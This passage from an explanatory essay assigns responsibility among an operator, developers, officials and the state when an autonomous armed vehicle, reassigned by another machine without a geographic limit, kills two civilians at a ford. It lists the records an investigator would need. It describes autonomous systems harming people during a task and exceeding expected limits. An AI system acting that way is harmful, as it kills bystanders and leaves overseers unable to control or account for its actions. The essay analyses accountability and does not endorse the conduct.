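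The operator would have little to answer for if the training material described F as an escort that stays with its vehicle, and even less if they followed the approved procedure and then lost the link. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they had little control over. An army could put the operator in that position by blaming them simply because their name is on the last approval.

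#### Developers and procurers

Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that the military hierarchy already divides responsibility between levels, and that a weapon's creators and the civilian and military leaders in charge of it can share responsibility. In this case, an engineer chose to let a new leader move armed vehicles. Testers may have tested the loss of a leader and an armed escort separately but never together. If F went through the American senior review, named officials approved it after checking, among other things, that its design accounted for risks to "non-targets". If F skipped the review under an exemption, the department should have documented why.

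Sharing responsibility fits the facts better than blaming one person, but each share may be too small for anyone to face a penalty. Each party's share should also depend on its power to prevent harm. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House memorandum also aims to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without government approval. A supplier under such terms is still responsible for a defect that it hid, but it has less control over how the army uses the product, so more of the responsibility for a harmful use falls on the officials who wrote the terms.

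#### The state

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation where appropriate. The families at the ford would not need to identify a guilty engineer or officer. They would still have to show that somebody's conduct broke the law, and some mistaken attacks are lawful.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when no individual acted with criminal intent. This would give victims' families a better claim to compensation, but it would not satisfy someone who agrees with Sparrow that a person must be answerable. States have also seldom let foreign victims sue them over a war.

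These replies are compatible. According to Prompt Media, the UN holds that both states and the people involved remain responsible and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. In this case, the state has the clearest duty to answer for the two deaths. The commander and the designers share the blame for letting D move F without a geographical limit, in proportion to what each knew. However, there may be no crime that a court could punish.

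### What an investigator would need

An investigator could apply none of these arguments without knowing who approved what and what each machine did.

| Record | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| The operator's order, the tasks the software made from it, and the screen at the time of approval | Whether the operator had reason to expect that F could leave C |
| E's last heartbeats, the votes and the term numbers | Whether E was really lost and D was properly in charge |
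| D's map, scores and priorities when it moved F | Why F got the job at the ford, and whether the same inputs produce the same result |
| F's images, classification and firing rules | What F detected, and whether the shot followed its rules |
| The state of every radio link | Whether a person or another machine could have stopped F |
| Software versions, test results, training material, reviews and waivers | What the commander, the developers and the officials knew beforehand |

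A log of approvals provides only part of the evidence needed to determine who is responsible. Each vehicle should also copy its most important records to several others, since the vehicle that caused the harm may not survive.

Outsiders often have much less evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and drones recovered from other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. A wreck may show what the software could do, but the orders and approvals are more likely to be on the attacker's computers. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons technology that "relevant personnel" can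 audit, but that requirement gives victims and foreign investigators no right to see the records.
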